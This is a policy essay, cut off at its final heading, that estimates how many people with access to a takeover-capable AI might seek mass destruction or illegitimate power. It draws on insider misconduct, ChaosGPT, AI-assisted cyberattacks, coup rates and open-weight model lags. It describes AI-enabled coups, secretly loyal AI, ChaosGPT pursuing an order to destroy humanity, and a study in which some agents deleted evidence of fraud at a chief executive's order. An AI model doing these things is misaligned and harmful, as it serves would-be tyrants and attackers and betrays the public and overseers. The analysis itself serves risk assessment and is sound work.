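The companies do not publish how many people have each kind of access, and the number depends on what counts as access. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, says in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* that a few hundred to a few thousand top experts drive progress in AI algorithms. Most of them work on one part of a system alongside colleagues who would notice a major change. Readers of Anthropic's security policy have disagreed about how many insiders have the deepest access. Some put the number at 50 to 100, and others at 2,000 to 3,000 because they read the definition as covering everyone who can reach machines that process the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

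A reasonable guess is that dozens of people at each leading AI company could change how its strongest model is trained if their colleagues did not object, and that several thousand could use the model. Very few, if any, could retrain it for their own ends without anyone else's consent. The number who could do so matters most for illegitimate total power and is the hardest for outsiders to learn.

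Contractors can greatly increase the number of people who use AI models without full safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the company's risk report. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic worries about.

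Anthropic later had one of its models search every message the workers had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people were supposed to seek harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is one of the few records of AI access that give both the number of misuse cases and the number of people with access. Even if all 50,000 people had access for the full eleven months, that is only 46,000 person-years, so by the rule of three the yearly rate of misuse could be as high as 65 per million. This limit is far too high to rule out one malicious person in a million. People who did not know that the filters were off also had little reason to attempt misuse.

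| Group | Person-years | Attacks or misuse | Yearly rate per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet or Russian leaders, since 1960 | 132 | 0 | Below 23,000 |
| Airline pilots, since 1990 | About 7 million | 3–7 | 0.4–1 |
| Americans cleared for dangerous pathogens, since 2001 | About 250,000 | 1 (disputed culprit) | 0.1–22 |
| Anthropic's outside workers, 2025–2026 | At most 46,000 | 0 found | Below 65 |

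### Known misconduct at AI developers

Staff of AI companies have broken rules by using their trusted access to change how a chatbot answers the public. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, in breach of its policies, and promised stricter review. It did not name the person. Three months earlier the company had blamed another employee for an instruction that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

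ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously disrupting a research team's model training, and it sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Chinese media reported that he was unhappy with how the company allocated computing resources.

Theft is better documented because prosecutors pursue it. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. He stole them while building ties with Chinese technology firms. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no sign that he had improperly obtained model weights, source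 code or customer data, and that the complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings. A court has ordered him to stay in custody (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*), but no jury has heard the case.

Contractors have also gone beyond their assigned work. Anthropic confirmed in 2026 that a few of them had gained unauthorised access to its models, including Mythos Preview, and kept it for several weeks. The company cut off the access within a day of learning about it, and nobody had taken model weights.

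No one in these cases is known to have sought takeover or mass destruction. The apparent motives were politics, resentment, money, espionage and perhaps curiosity. If 20,000 people worked closely with leading models over the past three years, half a dozen known cases would be about one per 10,000 people a year, and there must be others that nobody detected or made public. Ordinary misconduct is common enough that any large developer should expect some. The absence of takeover attempts is much weaker evidence about how many staff would try one, because no existing model could have carried one out.

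### The argument that leaders are likeliest to try

Leaders may be a greater danger than junior staff. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that the people most likely to stage a coup with AI are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials. It considers AI systems that surpass top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

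The argument rests on what these people's positions would let them do. AI could do work for which a leader now needs soldiers and officials, who could then no longer stop an illegal order by refusing it. A leader could also have AI systems built that openly obey him above the law, or that appear neutral but are secretly loyal to him. A few executives or officials could keep the strongest models to themselves, for respectable-sounding reasons of security or productivity, and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. An engineer might manage some of this for a while, but a chief executive can order it and decide who is allowed to check on it.

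Forethought points out that executives and heads of state have everyday reasons to want obedient AI systems, and that some might consider seizing power only once they saw a clear opportunity. According to the podcast's host, Davidson does not think that anyone at the leading companies is planning a coup today. Someone who interviewed these leaders now might therefore find none who are malicious and still underestimate how many will be later.

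Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years at about 10 percent, compared with about 2 percent for a coup without AI. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he calls the 10 percent figure "very made up" and gives his rough reasoning for it. He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will develop superintelligent systems, that few effective checks will constrain their chief executives, and that those executives will want somewhat more power. He is less certain that a leader would do something flagrantly wrong before the world had put safeguards in place, and that the plan would work technically. He gives each of these two steps about a 40 percent chance, or 16 percent together, which he treats as in the same range as 10. He adds that the figure should perhaps be higher, because a coup could come from either a company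 or the government.

The first step of Davidson's estimate, a 40 percent chance that some leader makes the attempt, is more informative about who would try than the final figure. That is a very high rate for such a small group. If ten people held a suitable position over the period, each would have about a 5 percent chance of trying. A head of state who governs for five years has about the same chance of attempting a self-coup, although Davidson did not derive his figure from coup records.

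Davidson himself raises technical objections. A real military would use hundreds of different AI systems. Contractors and security officers who already fear Chinese interference would inspect them. A company worried about its AI pursuing goals of its own might also hesitate to trust it with a coup. These obstacles mostly lower the chance of success, but they might also deter some attempts, as poor prospects seem to deter self-coups.

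There is also little evidence that company heads behave like heads of state. Coup records cover politicians and soldiers, and almost no chief executive has tried to overthrow a government, though few have had an army to do it with. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who owned the Russian mercenary company Wagner, did have one, and in June 2023 he sent it towards Moscow. He said he wanted to remove the military leadership, not the president, and he called off the march within a day. One mutiny is not enough to estimate a rate, but it suggests that other executives have been restrained partly because they lack soldiers.

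Leading developers forbid their models to help anyone take power illegitimately. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how much models help users who want to shift power, cites such a rule in Anthropic's policies. Such a rule constrains customers and most employees, but a chief executive may be able to change it. Davidson accuses Musk of openly altering Grok's instructions to promote political views he likes. When an employee changed Grok's instructions without permission, xAI called it a breach of policy. A change that an owner makes or orders is company policy, so a count of misconduct would not include it.

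Davidson considers the risk greater in autocracies such as China and Russia, because their rulers have already concentrated much of the power and would need AI only to make it permanent.

### What screening removes and what it misses

Employers can screen out people with criminal records, false credentials or undisclosed foreign ties, and this probably deters some others from applying. But these checks depend on what the employer can find out. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other experts concluded that Ivins's psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it when he started work. Lubitz had interrupted his pilot training because of severe depression, and the authorities let him fly on condition that it did not return. When he fell ill again, he saw several doctors, none of whom told his employer. *OpenAI worker terminated after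 recording device found at company* (Carter, 2026) reports that the engineer whom prosecutors accuse of bugging OpenAI had passed its hiring process in 2025.

Screening at hiring also misses people who change later. The US military continually monitors people who handle nuclear weapons, and in the mid-1970s it removed about 5,000 of some 120,000 from this work each year, roughly 4 percent. All those removed had passed the first check. The most common reasons for removal were drugs, alcohol and misconduct, and presumably hardly any of these people wanted to start a war. In October 2023 Joseph Emerson, an experienced pilot who was off duty, tried to shut down the engines of an airliner with more than 80 people aboard, but the crew stopped him. He had been mourning a friend, had barely slept for days and had taken hallucinogenic mushrooms, and he said he believed he was dreaming.

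Screening at hiring works better the longer intentions last. If willingness to commit mass murder were a lifelong trait, a perfect check at hiring would remove everyone who had it. But suppose people stay in a job for ten years, each has the same small chance every year of becoming willing, and the willingness lasts a year on average. The same check would then remove only about one in eleven of those who are willing when hired or at some point during the job, because the other ten become willing after they join.

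Repeated checks catch more people, but they also give employees a reason to hide their problems. An airline that grounded every pilot who admitted to suicidal thoughts would lose about 4 percent of its pilots, nearly all of them harmless, and the rest would learn not to admit such thoughts. Requiring two people to agree to a dangerous act works even if nobody knows what either of them intends. If one person in 10,000 were willing to commit the act and pairs formed at random, one pair in 100 million would consist of two willing people. The protection is much weaker when one of the two can choose or dismiss the other.

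Fitness screening and two-person rules do little to constrain top leaders. An American officer who launches nuclear missiles must stay certified as mentally fit and act together with a second officer, but the president can order a launch without certification or anyone else's approval.

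## What users have asked AI systems to do, and what happened when attacks became cheaper

Very few people ever command missiles or fly airliners, but hundreds of millions give instructions to AI systems. In April 2023, one user told an AI system to destroy humanity.

### ChaosGPT

The system was a version of Auto-GPT, free software that lets a language model split a goal into smaller tasks, search the web and keep working without further instructions. Auto-GPT's developer released it on 30 March 2023. Six days later, according to Know Your Meme, a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted a video of the system running, and the video got over 119,000 views.

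An unnamed user told ChaosGPT, an autonomous AI program, to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, and set it to run until it succeeded. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that the program searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961. It started a second AI agent to do more research, but that agent replied that it was focused on peace, and ChaosGPT failed to persuade it. The only effect on the outside world was two tweets to an account with 19 followers.

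The video is good evidence that someone will give such an instruction, but poor evidence that this person wanted the program to carry it out. The goals conflict, since destroying humanity would leave no one to dominate. Someone with a serious plan would also have had little reason to film it for an audience. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* calls the project a macabre or entertaining experiment, depending on the viewer. The program ran on GPT-3.5, a model far too weak to kill anyone, so the user risked nothing by giving the instruction.

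If an AI were capable of takeover, an insincere instruction could be as deadly as a sincere one. Most people who were joking would presumably stop if they believed the system would obey, because they would die too. But some would not believe it, and others would trust the developer's safeguards to block the request. A researcher might also give the instruction as a test and then lose control of the system. These people would cause a catastrophe by mistake, so they are not malicious principals, but their instructions would look much the same in a log as those of someone who meant them.

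Auto-GPT received more than 100,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the software site GitHub within about a month. If 100,000 people ran it and one of them gave it this goal, the rate was ten per million, or ten times Bostrom's guess for the apocalyptic residual. Others may have tried the same thing without posting a video, so the rate of such instructions could easily be higher, though the rate of sincere ones could still have been zero.

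### What developers publish about dangerous users

AI companies can see far more user instructions than any YouTube audience can, but they publish little data from which a rate could be calculated. The most useful recent figure comes from OpenAI, which said on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. The company gave no breakdown of that number (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no baseline (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026).

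ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so 200 referrals in three months is about 0.9 per million users a year. The true rate is lower, because more people use ChatGPT over a quarter than in any one week. This rate is close to Bostrom's one in a million only by coincidence, since a referral may concern a threat against a former partner, or a novelist whose research looked alarming. If one referral in 50 concerned someone who wanted mass destruction, OpenAI would have found four such people in the quarter, or one for every 225 million weekly users.

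The number of referrals also depends on the company's rules. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a young Canadian's account over violent content and considered telling the police, but decided the case did not show a credible and imminent risk. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI then discovered that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. The company has since relaxed its conditions for contacting the police, so a later rise in referrals would not show that users had become more violent.

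In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users, about 1.2 million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A similar rate for violence would be much better evidence of intent than the number of referrals, and OpenAI may soon have the data to calculate one. ChatGPT will start ending conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause accounts that have several such conversations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

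The developers' threat reports, by contrast, describe selected operations in detail to help other companies recognise them. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts that promoted a supposed research institute in Israel whose "sovereignty" index rated Russia favourably. The campaign seems to have reached few people. Its organisers wanted to persuade the public, so they probably did not want to kill everyone. Analysts choose such cases because they are instructive, so the reports can't be used to estimate how common any kind of misuse is. A cluster of accounts may also belong to a single team, which would count as one principal.

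System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, contain many test results on CBRN weapons. Evaluators write the requests in these tests, so the results show how a model responds but not how often people make such requests. No leading developer appears to publish a regular count of ordinary customers who seek help with such weapons.

Even a complete count of flagged requests would include many from people with no harmful intent. When Anthropic searched contractors' messages, nearly all the transcripts it flagged came from its own teams or from test exercises. Among the general public, the harmless requests would come instead from students, thriller writers and people testing the filter.

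The same count would miss many people who do intend harm. Developers cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. When a criminal buys access from an illegal reseller, developers see only the reseller, so one banned account may have had hundreds of users with bad intentions or none. A careful plotter can also split a plan into questions that each look harmless.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

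Police and court records identify several attackers who used chatbots. Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla truck that then exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and in his notes he called the attack a wake-up call for the country. The court file on a student charged with killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 includes his conversations with ChatGPT. Investigators also found chatbot queries by Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber. He is the only one of these men known to have wanted all life to end.

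These cases are weak evidence that AI makes people willing to kill, because chatbots are so widely used. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 58 percent of Americans under 30 had used ChatGPT, so more than half of young attackers would have used it for something even if they were no different from their peers. Twenty years ago they would have typed similar questions into a search engine. Stronger evidence would be an attacker who had given up on a plan for lack of skill and returned to it once a chatbot could help. The attackers named here used guns, a vehicle or explosives, which people with the same motives used long before chatbots existed.

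### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Hacking is a better test of whether cheaper means bring out more attackers, because AI has made it much cheaper and many organisations record the results. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an alliance of American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand intelligence agencies, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but on 22 September Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that, as of 3 November, experts still had not seen the number of flaws being exploited rise in step with the number being found.

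Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let an AI model search a target for weaknesses and exploit them with little human direction. Security professionals wrote them to test their clients' defences, but attackers paired them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

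The rise had therefore begun weeks before the experts recognised it, so it would have been wrong to conclude in early October that few people wanted to use the new tools. A few months without apparent misuse after a more dangerous technology spreads would be equally weak evidence that nobody wants to misuse it.

Japan has the clearest figures. Companies there must report personal data leaks to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) give the number of reports of unauthorised access.

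| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | Fewer than 200 a month | Below 6.6 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate of breaches in early October was at least eight times that of the spring and 15 times the previous year's average. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications companies, so the full number was higher.

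Security companies saw a much smaller increase. IT Pro's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026) cites a Reuters survey in which 16 of them reported 30 to 100 percent more breaches than a year earlier. Part of the difference may arise because companies can't record a breach as a case when they turn the client away. Sygnia, an Israeli firm that helps hacked organisations, ran out of staff on 29 October, according to The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026).

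### More attackers or busier attackers

The number of breach reports depends on how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes, what share of attempts succeed and how many victims report each success. If attackers in Japan made twice as many attempts, doubled their success rate and caused twice as many reports per success, the total would rise eightfold with no new attackers.

Each of these increases is plausible. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC says the frameworks work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and learn from failure immediately. Many Japanese companies share cloud providers, so one break-in can produce reports from several of them. Some of the growth in Japan may also have come from attackers who previously targeted other countries. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling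 Rise in Cyberattacks* argues that the Japanese language used to shield companies from foreign hackers and that AI has removed this protection.

The British evidence is also hard to interpret because defenders may now notice a larger share of attacks. The new frameworks are easier to spot than humans working quietly.

The best evidence that individual attackers became busier is the headline of TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, which reports that hackers were launching so many attacks that they had no time to collect ransoms. If the number of gangs had grown as fast as the number of attacks, each gang would have had about as many victims to negotiate with as before. Some experts in the earlier cyber risk study had doubted that gangs would want to attack more often, but at least some gangs evidently did in the autumn.

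Anthropic described an earlier example in August 2025, when a single criminal used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. But another case in the same report suggests that AI is also enabling new criminals, because a ransomware seller in Britain apparently could not have written the product without Claude. Johnson's account of an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina also shows how little skill some attacks now require. The attacker named the target and asked for a way in, and within 90 minutes the AI agent had found and exploited a flaw. However, the analyst at the security company CrowdStrike who described that case also said that his company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI, which sounds more like known criminals changing their methods than an influx of beginners.

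The security firms' figures suggest that the number of attackers at most roughly doubled. This assumes that each attacker was at least as active and as successful as a year earlier, in which case the number of attackers cannot have grown faster than the number of breaches. The limit would be higher if firms missed many breaches or if beginners attacked less often than established gangs. In modelling bioterrorism, Righetti assumes that the rate of attempts doubles once AI makes the task easier. The autumn's figures are consistent with a doubling, but equally consistent with no change in the number of attackers.

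### Profit, power and omnicide

Most hackers break into companies for money, so they have more reason to attack when attacks become cheaper. An attack expected to bring in $10,000 is not worth making if it takes $12,000 worth of labour, but it becomes profitable if AI cuts the cost to $1,000. Lower costs don't have the same effect on most people's willingness to kill everyone. Nearly everyone sees the death of humanity as the worst possible result and would refuse to cause it even if doing so were free. A lower cost brings in only people who already want that result, and the cyberattacks are not evidence of how many of them there are. Ransomware gangs are an especially poor model for such people because the gangs need living victims who can pay.

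The comparison is more useful for the narrow question of how quickly people act on a wish they already have. Hackers adopted the new frameworks within months, although the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited. People like Linkola might respond as quickly to an easy and certain means of mass killing. But hackers can see a tool work for others before they use it, which nobody could do with a weapon of extinction.

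Cybercrime is a somewhat better guide to people who would take power if the chance arose. Like money, power appeals to ordinary motives, so an easier and safer route to it could lead people with no plan to try. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase hostile actors' speed and scale but not change their goals much. If the same holds in politics, leaders who now want slightly more power than the law allows would attempt more self-coups without becoming more malevolent.

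Even here, the analogy between hackers and political leaders is loose. A hacker who fails can try another company the next day, often from a country that will not extradite him, while a leader who fails at a self-coup usually loses office and may go to prison. Many hackers had also broken the law before AI made it easier. If most of the autumn's attacks came from these hackers, the first to use AI for an illegal seizure of power may be leaders who have already begun to evade the limits on their office, and law-abiding leaders may be much slower to follow.

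## How many malicious principals there would be at different breadths of access

We can estimate the number of malicious principals by multiplying a rate of intent by the number of people who could direct a takeover-capable AI without anyone else's consent. Nobody knows how many people that will be, so the estimate covers four cases. Access might be limited to 20 leaders, such as the heads of the main AI companies and the heads of state and officials with authority over them. It might also include 10,000 insiders at developers and government agencies, a million specialists such as vetted scientists and security engineers, or a billion users, roughly as many as ChatGPT has. Each larger group includes the smaller ones.

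### The estimate

The table uses three assumed rates for omnicidal people. For total power, it uses the rate at which heads of state attempt self-coups, about 1 percent a year, and assumes a rate of one in a million a year for everyone else. The numbers are for the first year of access and assume that all the omnicidal people act in that year.

| Who has access | Omnicidal, 1 in 10 million | Omnicidal, 1 in 100 million | Omnicidal, 1 in a billion | Bids for total power |
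|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 leaders | 0.000002 | 0.0000002 | 0.00000002 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 insiders | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.21 |
| 1 million specialists | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.2 |
| 1 billion users | 100 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 |

When access is narrow, nearly all the danger comes from people who want power. Twenty leaders would together make about one bid for power every five years. The chance that any of the 10,000 insiders wants everyone dead is only one in a thousand, even at the highest omnicidal rate. With a billion users, people who want power are still more numerous, but omnicidal people probably have access too. If the expected number of omnicidal users is one, there is still a 37 percent chance that there are none.

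The evidence for each omnicidal rate is weak. One in 10 million is a tenth of Bostrom's guess for the apocalyptic residual, a broader group. That rate would fit the FBI's figures if one in forty of its nihilistic extremism cases involved someone who would kill everyone, but the FBI has not published the true share. One in a billion would mean eight people worldwide, close to the "handful" that Kallenborn and Ackerman expect from human variety alone.

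Between 1999 and 2025, two Americans, Eric Harris and Guy Bartkus, carried out attacks after expressing a wish for all people or all life to end. That is one attacker a year for every 4 billion people. If each held the wish for five years, people like them made up about one in 800 million Americans at any time. The middle rate of one in 100 million therefore assumes that for each person who attacked, about seven others had the same wish and did not attack.

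The true rate could be well outside this range. At most five groups seriously attempted to kill without limit between 1990 and 2024, which suggests a rate below one in a billion, though hardly anyone had the means to try. But surveys cannot rule out a rate 200,000 times the highest one in the table.

The power-seeking rate for ordinary people is the least certain number of all. Two rough arguments put it at about one in a million. Terrorists carried out 1.4 attacks a year per million people in the 2010s, and most of them wanted political change, though few wanted to rule alone. About one person in 10,000 at AI developers commits known misconduct each year, so if one offender in a hundred would seek total power given the chance, the rate would also be one in a million. Both estimates could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

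### How far the result depends on the rates

The conclusion about narrow access holds even if the estimates are far off. The number of omnicidal people among 10,000 insiders would match the leaders' yearly number of bids for power only if one person in 50,000 were omnicidal, 200 times the highest assumed rate.

This conclusion would also hold if the figure for leaders were much too high. Only about one self-coup in five suspends or annuls the constitution, so counting only those would reduce the 0.2 bids a year to 0.04. If instead only two of the twenty leaders were heads of state and the other eighteen would never try, the 0.2 would fall to 0.02, which is still 20 times the highest omnicidal figure for insiders.

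The estimate could also be far too low. The record of self-coups would also fit a world where a tenth or even half of leaders are willing to attempt one but rarely get a good opportunity. A takeover-capable AI could give all the willing leaders that opportunity at once, and two to ten of the twenty would then try.

Under wide access, the result depends much more on the assumptions. Omnicidal people would match the leaders' 0.2 bids a year only if access reached 2 million people at the highest omnicidal rate, 20 million at the middle rate or 200 million at the lowest. If only one person in 10 billion were omnicidal, a group of a billion users would have about a 90 percent chance of including none.

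These figures assume that people who get access are no more likely to be malicious than everyone else. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* mentions the extreme case of someone who acquires a skill specifically to end civilisation. If omnicidal people were a hundred times as likely as others to become approved specialists, the highest figure for a million specialists would rise from 0.1 to 10. Strict vetting could lower it, but only by excluding people whose intentions leave a trace.

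### From willingness to a serious attempt

Many people who would order mass destruction or an illegitimate seizure of total power have never been able to act. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the wish to end the world is more common than one might assume, and that those who have it have mostly lacked the competence to carry it out. They may also lose interest, get caught or need help from other people.

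The table follows 100 omnicidal people past each obstacle, once without AI and once with a takeover-capable AI that obeys them.

| Obstacle | Share who pass without AI | People left | Share who pass with AI | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1% | 1 | 100% | 100 |
| Persistence | 5% | 0.05 | 35% | 35 |
| Secrecy | 32% | 0.016 | 32% | 11 |
| Accomplices | 18% | 0.003 | 100% | 11 |

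The competence share is Righetti's estimate of how many science graduates could engineer an epidemic virus alone, so it is generous for ordinary users. With the AI, a user would only have to give the instruction. The persistence shares are the proportions of people Righetti's experts expected to continue for a year and for three months, because the table assumes that AI shortens the project from a year to three months. The secrecy share is the proportion of adult terrorist plots that security services recently failed to stop. The accomplice share is the chance that none of six recruits informs, as in the example based on RISE.

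AI therefore raises the number of serious attempts almost 4,000-fold without making anyone more malicious. If ten of the billion users were omnicidal, about one would make a serious attempt, and if only one were, the chance of an attempt would be about one in ten.

The shares come from different kinds of plot, and multiplying them assumes the obstacles are independent. They probably aren't, because a patient and disciplined person is also likely to be competent and discreet. The figure without AI is therefore probably too low, and the true increase is probably smaller than 4,000-fold. The table also assumes the police get no better at finding such people, though they would have AI too.

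### AI in place of accomplices

Leaders already have money, expert staff and a legitimate reason to meet generals, so most of these obstacles hardly affect them. Their main obstacle is that they need other people to cooperate. Forethought points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. When a self-coup fails, it is usually because some of these people defect.

A leader could escape this dependence without replacing all of them. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so an obedient force of drones and robots might be enough. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their effect if AI systems could do the strikers' work. After the coup, the new ruler could replace even loyal supporters. Supporters who foresaw this would have a strong reason not to help, but the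 plotters might no longer need their help.

Lone individuals could get human help without revealing their purpose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents could soon plan a crime and hire people with the necessary skills, telling each only what their task requires. Aum Shinrikyo worked partly this way, since many of the people who built its sarin factory probably did not know what it was for. Hired helpers who do not know the plan cannot inform on it, though they may notice that something is wrong.

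An AI system that refuses illegal orders would restore some of the protection that now comes from needing human accomplices. Whether it refuses can depend on how its instructions are worded. Forethought imagines a military that trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never specifies which takes priority. The robots might obey an illegal order, even if nobody was planning a coup when the military bought them. Forethought therefore recommends explicit rules against helping with coups, and independent audits for secret loyalties.

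AI systems might also act as informers. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested agents whose chief executive ordered them to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and violence against a whistleblower. Some agents refused or tried to call for help, but others deleted the messages, in some cases after reasoning explicitly about the crime. So an AI workforce would not necessarily be more obedient than a human one, but a leader could choose models that obey. AI informers would be a reliable protection only if the leader could not replace or retrain them alone.

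Another safeguard is to require several people's consent. If any one of 20 leaders can act alone and each has a 1 percent chance of trying, there are 0.2 expected bids a year. If any two must agree, there are 190 possible pairs, and the chance that both members of a given pair are willing is one in 10,000, which lowers the figure to about 0.02. Requiring three would lower it to about 0.001. The true reduction would be smaller, because leaders can persuade, threaten or appoint one another. Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several providers and to ensure that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup.

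### The argument that someone will eventually give the order

Some people conclude from the numbers for wide access that a takeover or mass destruction is inevitable even if AI systems reliably obey their users. Their argument has three premises:

1. A very large number of people will be able to direct a takeover-capable AI.
2. At least one of them will want to use it for mass destruction or total power.
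3. Nobody else will be able to stop that person.

Herd (2024) argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that the first developers will probably build AI systems that follow orders, because this is easier than giving a system good values and suits people who like power. They could then use their lead to prevent anyone else from building such a system, but they will probably hold back because this would be dangerous and might start a nuclear war. More and more people will therefore get AI systems that can improve themselves, until somebody tells one to hide, grow stronger and take over. Herd considers this outcome frighteningly likely but not inevitable.

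Herd argues that even without an omnicidal person, people who would rather live in peace may attack if whoever attacks first wins, because they fear that someone else will. The number of people willing to attack would then rise with the number who have access, and a fixed rate of intent would understate it. Nuclear deterrence has prevented such attacks so far, but only nine states have had to deter one another. Herd thinks humanity could survive a similar standoff between a handful of AI owners for a while, but not indefinitely.

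If a billion people had access, it would be fairly safe to accept the premise that at least one would be willing. Even the lowest rate gives a 63 percent chance of an omnicidal user, and people who want power would add to that. The other two premises are more doubtful. A catastrophe also becomes nearly certain only if all three hold for a long time, because under the survival formula a risk that falls quickly enough can add up to very little, even over an unlimited future.

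### Whether access will become wide

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the most obvious route from narrow to wide access, and they currently trail the leading closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

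Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across many kinds of task in early 2026. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found a hacking lag of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Tests with secret questions may be more accurate, because developers cannot train their models on them. On such tests, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months, compared with four to six on public tests.

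All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have had equally good private models earlier. If a company kept its best model to itself for a year, the lag would be a year longer.

A model that anyone can download may still be too large for most people's computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models within a year. People can also rent computers to run larger models. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price would exclude few people who wanted to misuse a similar model.

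If a takeover-capable AI followed the same pattern, only a few leaders would have access to it for perhaps six months. At 0.2 bids a year, the expected number of bids in that time would be only 0.1. But leaders who knew they would soon lose their advantage would have a reason to hurry, so the rate might be much higher in those months than in ordinary politics.

The pattern could also end. Governments have let companies publish today's models, which cannot take over the world, but this is weak evidence that they would let companies publish a model that could. In June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two of its strongest models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models and decided against it.

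An American ban would not bind Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models. One release anywhere would make access wide, and nobody could reverse it because people would already have copies. Keeping access narrow would also not remove the danger from leaders and might increase it, since their advantage would last longer.

### Whether willing people would go through with it

Some people who say they want humanity to end would probably back out once an AI system was ready to obey. If 99 in 100 backed out, the highest rate would give one omnicidal user instead of 100. No one has measured the share who would back out, because the choice has never arisen.

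Records of abandoned plots give only limited support to the idea that intent fades. Many of the plotters in START's records who abandoned CBRN weapons turned to conventional ones, so they still wanted to kill. Intent also takes time to fade. A year-long project gives people many chances to recover from a crisis or change their minds, but instructing an AI system takes a minute. A compulsory delay before the system carried out a dangerous instruction would restore some of that time, though a user who controlled the model could remove the delay.

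### Whether anyone could stop them

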